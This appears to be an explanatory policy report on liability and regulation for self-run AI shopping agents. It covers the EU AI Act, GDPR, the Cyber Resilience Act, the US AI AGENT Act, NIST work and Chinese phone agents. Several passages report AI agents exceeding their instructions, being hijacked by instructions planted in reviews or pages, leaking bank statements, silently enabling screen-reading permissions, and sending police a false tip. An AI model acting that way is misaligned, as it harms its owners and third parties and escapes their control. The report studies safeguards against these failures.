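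An enforcement attorney from New York told the panel that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. This would give providers a strong reason to fix their agents, and they can spread the losses over millions of customers. The rule works well for Gemini or ChatGPT. For OpenClaw with a cloud model, the only company that could be made to pay is the model's supplier, which didn't write the harness and may never have seen the spending limit. If the supplier had to pay, it would probably forbid people to use its model for shopping. When someone runs an open-weight model at home, there may be nobody who could be made to pay.

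Wagman suggests asking which party could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. The answer would vary with the failure, because the grocer could most easily remove a review with planted instructions, while the provider could most easily stop the agent from reordering when a page fails to load. The owner is often best placed to notice that nobody will be home to receive the vegetables.

Under this test, the owner of a self-run agent would bear many of the losses, having chosen the software and been able to give it a capped card. The grocer would still bear some, because it is responsible for its reviews. Arguing over who could have prevented a $64 mistake would soon cost more than $64, so card networks or regulators would have to decide in advance who pays for each common kind of failure.

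When the card networks introduced chip cards in the US, they announced that from October 2015 certain losses from counterfeit cards would fall on the issuer or the shop, whichever hadn't adopted the chip. Nobody had to buy new equipment, but those who didn't took on more risk. A similar rule for agents could make a shop bear the loss if it ignored the limits in a valid mandate, and an issuer bear it if it couldn't process the mandate.

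This could suit self-run agents well, because an owner with a wallet on their phone can sign a mandate without any provider's help, but that depends on how the networks define compliance. If only orders from agents on an approved list qualified, OpenClaw owners would always bear the loss, however carefully they had set their limits. Even a fair rule wouldn't cover the holiday, since a mandate for $5,000 of travel would have allowed every booking.

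Wagman also wants agents' providers to owe customers a duty of loyalty, like the one financial advisers owe their clients. OpenAI takes no share of ChatGPT Wallet purchases at launch, but a provider that later earned commissions would have a reason to recommend the $24 dishwasher tablets over an equally good $17 box. The duty would require it to disclose the commission and put the customer first. The customer could then claim the $7 difference, although it would be difficult to prove why the model chose the more expensive box.

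No provider earns commissions on an OpenClaw agent's purchases, so in that respect it is more independent than a commercial agent. But the model's publisher could have trained it to favour certain brands, and a loyalty rule for providers wouldn't cover a publisher that has no relationship with the owner. A loyal agent can also cause losses through incompetence, and the holiday agent may have been loyal and still misread the calendar.

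Insurance is the easiest proposal to extend to self-run agents because it doesn't require anyone to be at fault. If a household's agent places 144 orders a year, one in 100 goes wrong, and each mistake costs $40 after returns, the expected loss is about $58 a year. Most families would do better to bear that loss themselves than to pay an insurer's costs as well. Insurance makes more sense for rare, expensive mistakes such as the holiday.

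An insurer would have trouble pricing cover for a self-run agent, because the owner can change the model at any time and nobody collects figures on how often such agents fail. It could instead set conditions that don't depend on the software, such as a capped card and fresh approval for each nonrefundable purchase. It would also want the owner to pay the first part of any claim, since people with full cover have less reason to read the approval screen.

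Card networks can provide something similar. American Express announced in April 2026 that it would take on some liability for purchases made by agents. A network that does this can choose which agents qualify, and it will find it easier to include those backed by a large company. Wagman expects private standards to handle liability badly in general, because every company that helps write them would prefer the loss to fall on someone else. People who run their own agents mostly don't take part in writing these standards.

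## What do laws and standards require of agents that people run themselves?

Liability rules apply after a purchase has gone wrong, while duties to keep a log or provide an off switch apply beforehand. Lawmakers have mostly given those earlier duties to companies, so a person who runs OpenClaw at home to buy groceries has almost no such duties.

### Private users under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places most of its duties on providers and deployers. Providers develop an AI system, or have one developed, and put it on the market or into service under their own name. Deployers use an AI system under their own authority. The Act's definition of a deployer, reproduced on the European Commission's page *Article 3*, excludes people who use AI "in the course of a personal non-professional activity". A parent whose agent buys the family's coffee is therefore not a deployer.

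The exception depends on the activity, not the software. If the same parent sells second-hand clothes as a business and has the agent order packaging, they are probably a deployer for those orders. The European Commission's *Recital 13*, part of the Act's explanatory text, repeats the exception and notes that an AI system can affect people other than its user.

Someone who assembles their own agent might instead count as a provider, because the Act treats supplying a system for one's own use as putting it into service. This probably makes little practical difference, because the Act exempts most free and open-source AI systems unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to its transparency rules. The transparency rules require a system meant to talk to people to be designed so that they know it is AI. This could occasionally matter to a household, for example if its agent haggles with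 a private seller over a used pram.

### Would a shopping agent be high-risk?

The EU AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems. Providers must build these systems to record events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months would be long enough for most disputes about a purchase.

A shopping agent almost certainly isn't high-risk under the Act. The list of high-risk uses covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and the courts. The credit category includes a bank's system for scoring loan applicants, but doesn't extend to an agent that pays with a credit card. The Act also treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, which a shopping agent does not.

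Some features, such as emotion recognition, which is on the list, could change the answer. A kitchen speaker would be using emotion recognition if it detected stress in people's voices and suggested chocolate.

General-purpose agents are harder to classify because classification under the Act depends on the purpose the provider intended. A family could ask its grocery agent to rank applicants for a babysitting job, and recruitment is also on the list, but the agent's developer may never have intended that use. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the European Commission issued draft guidelines on classification at about the time of this summer's amendments, and the final version may clarify such cases.

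Even companies with high-risk systems don't have to keep these logs yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules from their original start date of August 2, 2026. According to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, the rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 to systems embedded in products.

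Publishers of general-purpose models have separate duties, such as documenting their models. Those with the most capable models must also assess risks and report serious incidents, but none of these duties gives a family a record of what its agent ordered.

### Personal data and product security

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a similar gap because it doesn't apply to people who handle personal data for purely personal or household purposes. A family can keep a log that includes a friend's address or a guest's request to the kitchen speaker without owing either person the notices and access rights that a company would.

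The exemption doesn't cover the businesses involved, so the grocer, the chat service and the supplier of a cloud model all still have duties. If the owner runs the model at home instead, one fewer company has a legal duty to protect the prompts.

In 2014, the EU's highest court ruled in *Ryneš* that the exemption didn't cover a householder whose security camera also filmed a public street. An agent that only orders food does nothing similar, but the exemption might not cover one that monitors a shared hallway for parcels.

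The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to setting useful requirements for the products themselves. It covers most connected hardware and software sold in the EU. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. From December 2027, when the main duties apply, they will also have to supply products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and normally provide security updates for at least five years. Smart-home assistants and operating systems face stricter checks than ordinary products.

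The Cyber Resilience Act also requires products to keep a security log of relevant internal activity, including access to data and functions, and to let the user opt out. It doesn't require a spending limit or a record of purchases, but it does require manufacturers to reduce the damage an incident can cause. AP2's designers consider it infeasible to prevent prompt injection, so a regulator could reasonably ask a company that sells a shopping agent how it limits what a hijacked agent can spend. It is uncertain whether regulators will read the law this way.

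OpenClaw's volunteers would probably not have the manufacturer's duties, because the law exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. An organisation that supports such software for commercial use may count as an "open-source software steward", which must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities. An owner who modifies the agent at home has no duties unless they supply the modified version to others commercially.

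### The AI AGENT Act

The most direct attempt to regulate shopping agents is the AI AGENT Act, a US bill. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia released a discussion draft on June 29, 2026 and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on July 21. It would give people a right to use agents on large online platforms. In exchange, the agents' providers would register with the FTC and make sure their agents act in users' interests.

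The June draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, calls such software a "custodial user agent". The user must expressly authorise it to deal with a large platform "in a transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". A platform is large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year, so Amazon would presumably qualify. The draft also covers personal finance services, so the biggest of the banks that now turn agents away might have to admit them.

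Under the draft, an agent must:

- keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request;
- follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations;
- take the care that an ordinarily prudent person would take;
- avoid benefiting itself at the user's expense;
- pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's specific permission.

No contract or consent form can waive these duties. An agent that bought a shirt after its owner had told it only to look for one would breach the second duty. One that chose a more expensive product to earn a commission would breach the fourth. The bill would still allow commissions from affiliate links if the agent doesn't put them above the customer's interests, according to the *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) from Senator Mark Warner's office.

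Platforms could still refuse an agent on security grounds, but they would have to file their security standards with the FTC and report the reasons for each refusal. The draft gives the agent's provider a provisional 14 days to fix the problem and a right to appeal to the FTC. For example, Amazon could not block Meta's Muse just because it preferred customers to use Alexa.

The draft also gives the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, 180 days from enactment to identify open protocols for agents or develop model standards where none exist. These would cover permissions that are limited in scope and easy to cancel, proof of an agent's identity and registration, immediate notice of a cancellation, and auditable records. AP2 and FIDO's work address some of the same needs, but the draft requires an open protocol to be free of licensing fees and patent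 restrictions, which would help people who run their own software.

Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) identify two large gaps in the introduced bill. It doesn't determine who bears the loss when a properly identified agent acts without authorisation, and it doesn't address agents that control the user's own browser and act "as" the user. The June draft leaves the first problem to a working group of government agencies, which would propose ways to protect businesses and the government from agents' fraud, misuse or genuine mistakes. The second gap matters more for self-run agents, because an OpenClaw owner could ignore registration and let the agent keep shopping through the owner's browser.

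The bill is not close to becoming law. The official record of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) shows that the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee on the day Warner introduced it. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, a member will have to introduce it again.

Other proposals face political resistance too. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, used a hearing on September 30 to promote a bill that would make technology companies liable for their agents' attacks. His call for regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. Such a bill would do little about an agent with no company behind it.

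### An owner who is also the provider

Warner's draft places a provider's duties on people who run their own agents, because its definition of a provider includes "a user who operates a custodial user agent on the user's own behalf". The owner of an OpenClaw agent would therefore have to register with the FTC, take reasonable measures to keep the agent within its duties, and maintain its records.

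Registration might be as simple as a short online form, because the draft lets the FTC set uniform terms and accept self-attestation. The FTC or an approved certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate each registration. If 100,000 owners registered at once, that would mean more than 550 evaluations a day, so any review of home-made agents would probably be superficial.

An owner who runs their own agent would also owe most of the duties to themselves. They would keep records to show to themselves on request, and probably nobody else would complain if they didn't. The draft bill also lets users tell their agent to delete its records. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) says the bill creates a registry for "trusted AI agents", but an owner's self-attested form would give a retailer such as Walmart little reason to trust the agent.

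Owners would benefit more from the rights that come with registration. They could use a platform's official interface without needing a company to negotiate for them, and they could appeal if the platform refused them access. The platform would have a registered person to contact when an agent misbehaves.

The duties would mean more in a shared household, where someone besides the owner would have a reason to want the agent's records. The special rule for owners covers a user who runs an agent for themselves and "not on behalf of any other user". It doesn't cover a parent whose agent also shops through a partner's Amazon account, but that parent might still count as a provider under the draft's general definition. The partner could then ask for a record of what the agent did. Warner probably did not mean to turn parents into regulated providers for their families. Davis Wright Tremaine read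 the introduced bill as assuming that people get their agents from other companies.

The required records also raise a technical problem. Goodman (2026), a law professor at Rutgers, argues in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* that nobody can yet produce a reliable record of what an agent did and why. She points out that a model's own account of its reasoning isn't dependable. For a purchase, it is much easier to record what the agent did than why. Ordinary code can record that the agent ordered two one-kilogram bags for $64, which is mostly what a household needs. The explanation for choosing those bags may never be reliable.

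Goodman also doubts that the FTC is independent enough to run the registry, because the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire commissioners of independent agencies in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). This concern is greater for self-run agents because, while a registry of companies is ordinary regulation, a government list of private people who run their own AI would need strict limits on its use.

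### NIST starts with the office

NIST has begun work on agents without waiting for the bill. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identifying software and AI agents and controlling what they may access. The centre asked for advice on verifying an agent's identity, limiting its permissions, keeping tamper-proof records of its actions and reducing the damage from prompt injection. A household needs all of these, but NIST is starting with agents inside organisations and leaving consumer agents for later. NIST also launched a wider initiative on agent standards in February. Its standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

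Organisations are a practical place to start because they already have lists of their users, an administrator and control over their own systems. Research on governing agents often assumes the same arrangement. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes a "policy engine" outside the agents that checks each proposed action against everything the agent has done so far. In its example, an agent reads a confidential database and then emails someone outside the company. Each step may be allowed on its own, but the sequence could leak data.

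The same thing can happen at home. If an agent has permission to read bank statements and message sellers, a planted instruction could lead it to send the statements to a seller. Permissions for separate apps wouldn't prevent this. The policy engine could, but Kaptein and colleagues designed it for an organisation's whole fleet of agents, with somebody to write the policies and decide how much risk to accept. A family that installed similar software would have to do that work itself or rely on someone else's defaults.

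A standard designed for offices may therefore be of limited use to consumers. If it requires an agent's identity to come from an employer's directory, an OpenClaw agent can't meet that requirement. The same standard could work for both offices and consumers if it accepted any key that a user has authorised.

### Agents on phones in China

China has had the most public dispute over agents on phones, but it had no settled rules for them as of March 2026. Its Personal Information Protection Law, like the GDPR, exempts people who handle data for personal or household affairs, so the debate has focused on phone makers, agent developers and apps.

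Some AI agents on phones use accessibility permissions, which are meant for assistive tools. Sacks describes a study of six phones with AI agents by the Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute. Without notifying the user, the agents could turn these permissions on and read everything on the screen, including bank card passwords and chat logs. Some phones turned the permissions off after a task, but others left them on after hailing a ride. The privacy experts interviewed for the study wanted users to get a notice before activation and a switch to control access, but the study described the actual situation as "rather chaotic".

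These are sensible minimum requirements, but a rule that only bans agents from using the accessibility service would exclude self-run agents and leave phone makers' agents in place. Downloaded agents such as Coati depend on that service, whereas a phone maker can give its own agent INJECT_EVENTS, the more powerful permission behind the Doubao phone. The ban could also harm disabled people who use an agent as their assistive tool.

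Dual authorisation would require the app's consent as well as the user's. The argument against this is that the data belongs to the phone's owner, who has already asked the agent to act. In one version, companies would negotiate the criteria for access among themselves, which would shut out self-run agents unless apps also published conditions that any agent could meet.

More consent requests may not protect users either. Wang Yuan, a data law scholar whom Sacks cites, suggests letting users adjust their consent as circumstances change, but warns that pop-ups stop working when there are too many. Chen Tianhao of Tsinghua University would instead have the agent recognise risky actions such as payments, suspend itself and return control to the user. Chen suggests this might become mandatory. Other proposals would keep chat logs and photo albums on the phone instead of sending them to the cloud,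 or set stricter rules for riskier tasks.

Regulators can realistically require a pause in an agent built into a phone, because they can test the phone before or after it goes on sale. But the owner of a self-run agent can remove the pause by editing a file.

### Who could carry the duty?

If the owner is a poor candidate for legal duties, a law could place duties on the companies whose products or services the agent uses. The table compares what each company can observe and change, and what a regulator could realistically check.

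| Candidate | What it can observe | What it can change | What a law could hold it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device maker | The device's hardware and software, but not its purchases | The protected chip and security updates | Protecting keys and fixing flaws for a stated period |
| Operating system developer | Which program uses which permission | Permissions, approval screens and activity logs | Giving users a clear switch and an accurate log |
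| App store | The apps it lists, and complaints about them | Which apps it lists | Reviewing agents and removing harmful ones |
| Agent developer | Its own code, and reported bugs | Default settings and later versions | Safe defaults and prompt fixes |
| Model publisher | Prompts, if it hosts the model; nothing if the owner runs a copy | The hosted model and future releases | Testing the model and disclosing known weaknesses |
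| Payment provider | Amounts, payees and times | Spending limits, tokens and refusals | Offering limits to every customer and enforcing them |

The agent's developer seems the natural choice for a legal duty because it wrote the software. A law could, for example, require agents to ask before spending money unless the owner changes the setting. Many people never change defaults, and OpenClaw's default of running commands on the host without asking shows that developers may choose convenience. But Kaptein and colleagues point out that nobody can audit, update or enforce a guardrail inside an agent independently of that agent. The duty would improve the software people download, but it wouldn't guarantee that the safeguards are still in place when the agent runs. It could also be hard to enforce against unpaid volunteers in several countries.

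App stores have less influence than they appear to. Google Play already restricts autonomous use of the accessibility service, and Coati's developers responded by distributing source code. Stricter duties on stores would probably push more agents outside them, where people get neither app review nor automatic updates.

Operating system developers have more power, but Google and Apple also offer their own agents. A duty to police other companies' agents would let them justify excluding competitors. Requiring them to provide neutral tools, such as an approval screen or log that works the same way for every agent, would be safer than letting them judge which agents are acceptable.

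Model publishers are the least directly involved in an agent's purchases. A company that hosts a model can close an account, but it may see only parts of the task. The publisher of an open-weight model can't recall downloaded copies, so it could reliably meet only duties that apply before release.

A payment provider is the easiest party to hold to a duty because it can enforce a spending limit even when the owner has changed everything else, and because banks already have regulators, customer records and complaints procedures. But the duty should cover only the spending limit, since the bank can't check what was bought.

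Banks could also respond to new duties by refusing self-run agents. Rules that require banks to enforce spending limits would therefore need to require them to offer those limits to people who run their own agents.

### The case against controls people can't remove

Most of these duties would leave owners free to change their own software. But some people may want to require a spending limit, log or off switch that the owner can't remove. That would mean locking the system software on a personal computer and blocking unapproved programs, because otherwise the owner could install another agent.

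Such rules would burden many people who have done nothing wrong. Security researchers need to take agents apart, and some disabled people need software that no large company makes. A compulsory log would also put the household's privacy at risk. Small projects would struggle to get approval, leaving the market to the companies that already control phones. It is also hard to see why the state should stop owners from wasting $200 of their own money.

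Such a rule might not work, because OpenClaw's code is public and anyone determined to avoid a control could use an old copy. Those who kept the control would mostly be people who were unlikely to misuse the agent anyway.

The best reply to "It's my computer" is that an agent can also harm other people. An agent run at home could send the police a false tip, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did, or place hundreds of orders that a small shop has to cancel. An attacker could take over thousands of agents at once. Children, and adults who struggle to manage money, may also live with an agent that somebody else set up.

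But these harms mostly happen when the agent reaches somebody else's system, where the shop, website or bank can set conditions. A shop can require a signed mandate without controlling what runs on the family's own devices. To protect people within the household, a law could require devices to offer limits that a parent can protect with a passcode. The Cyber Resilience Act takes a similar approach to security logs, which manufacturers must provide but users can turn off.

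Goodman traces the AI AGENT Act's approach to a precedent in US telecommunications law, the 1968 *Carterfone* decision, which made telephone companies let customers attach their own devices to the network. To protect the network, regulators later required manufacturers to register their equipment, and customers could then plug in any registered phone.

The US rules for home-built radio equipment are even closer to the case of a self-run agent. People may build up to five devices for personal use without authorisation. Builders are expected to follow good engineering practice as far as they can, and to stop using a device if regulators tell them it is causing harmful interference. A similar rule would let people run any agent at home without registering it, but require them to disconnect it if an authority told them it was harming others. An agent that used an ordinary browser could be hard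 to trace, but a shop would at least know whose account had placed the orders.
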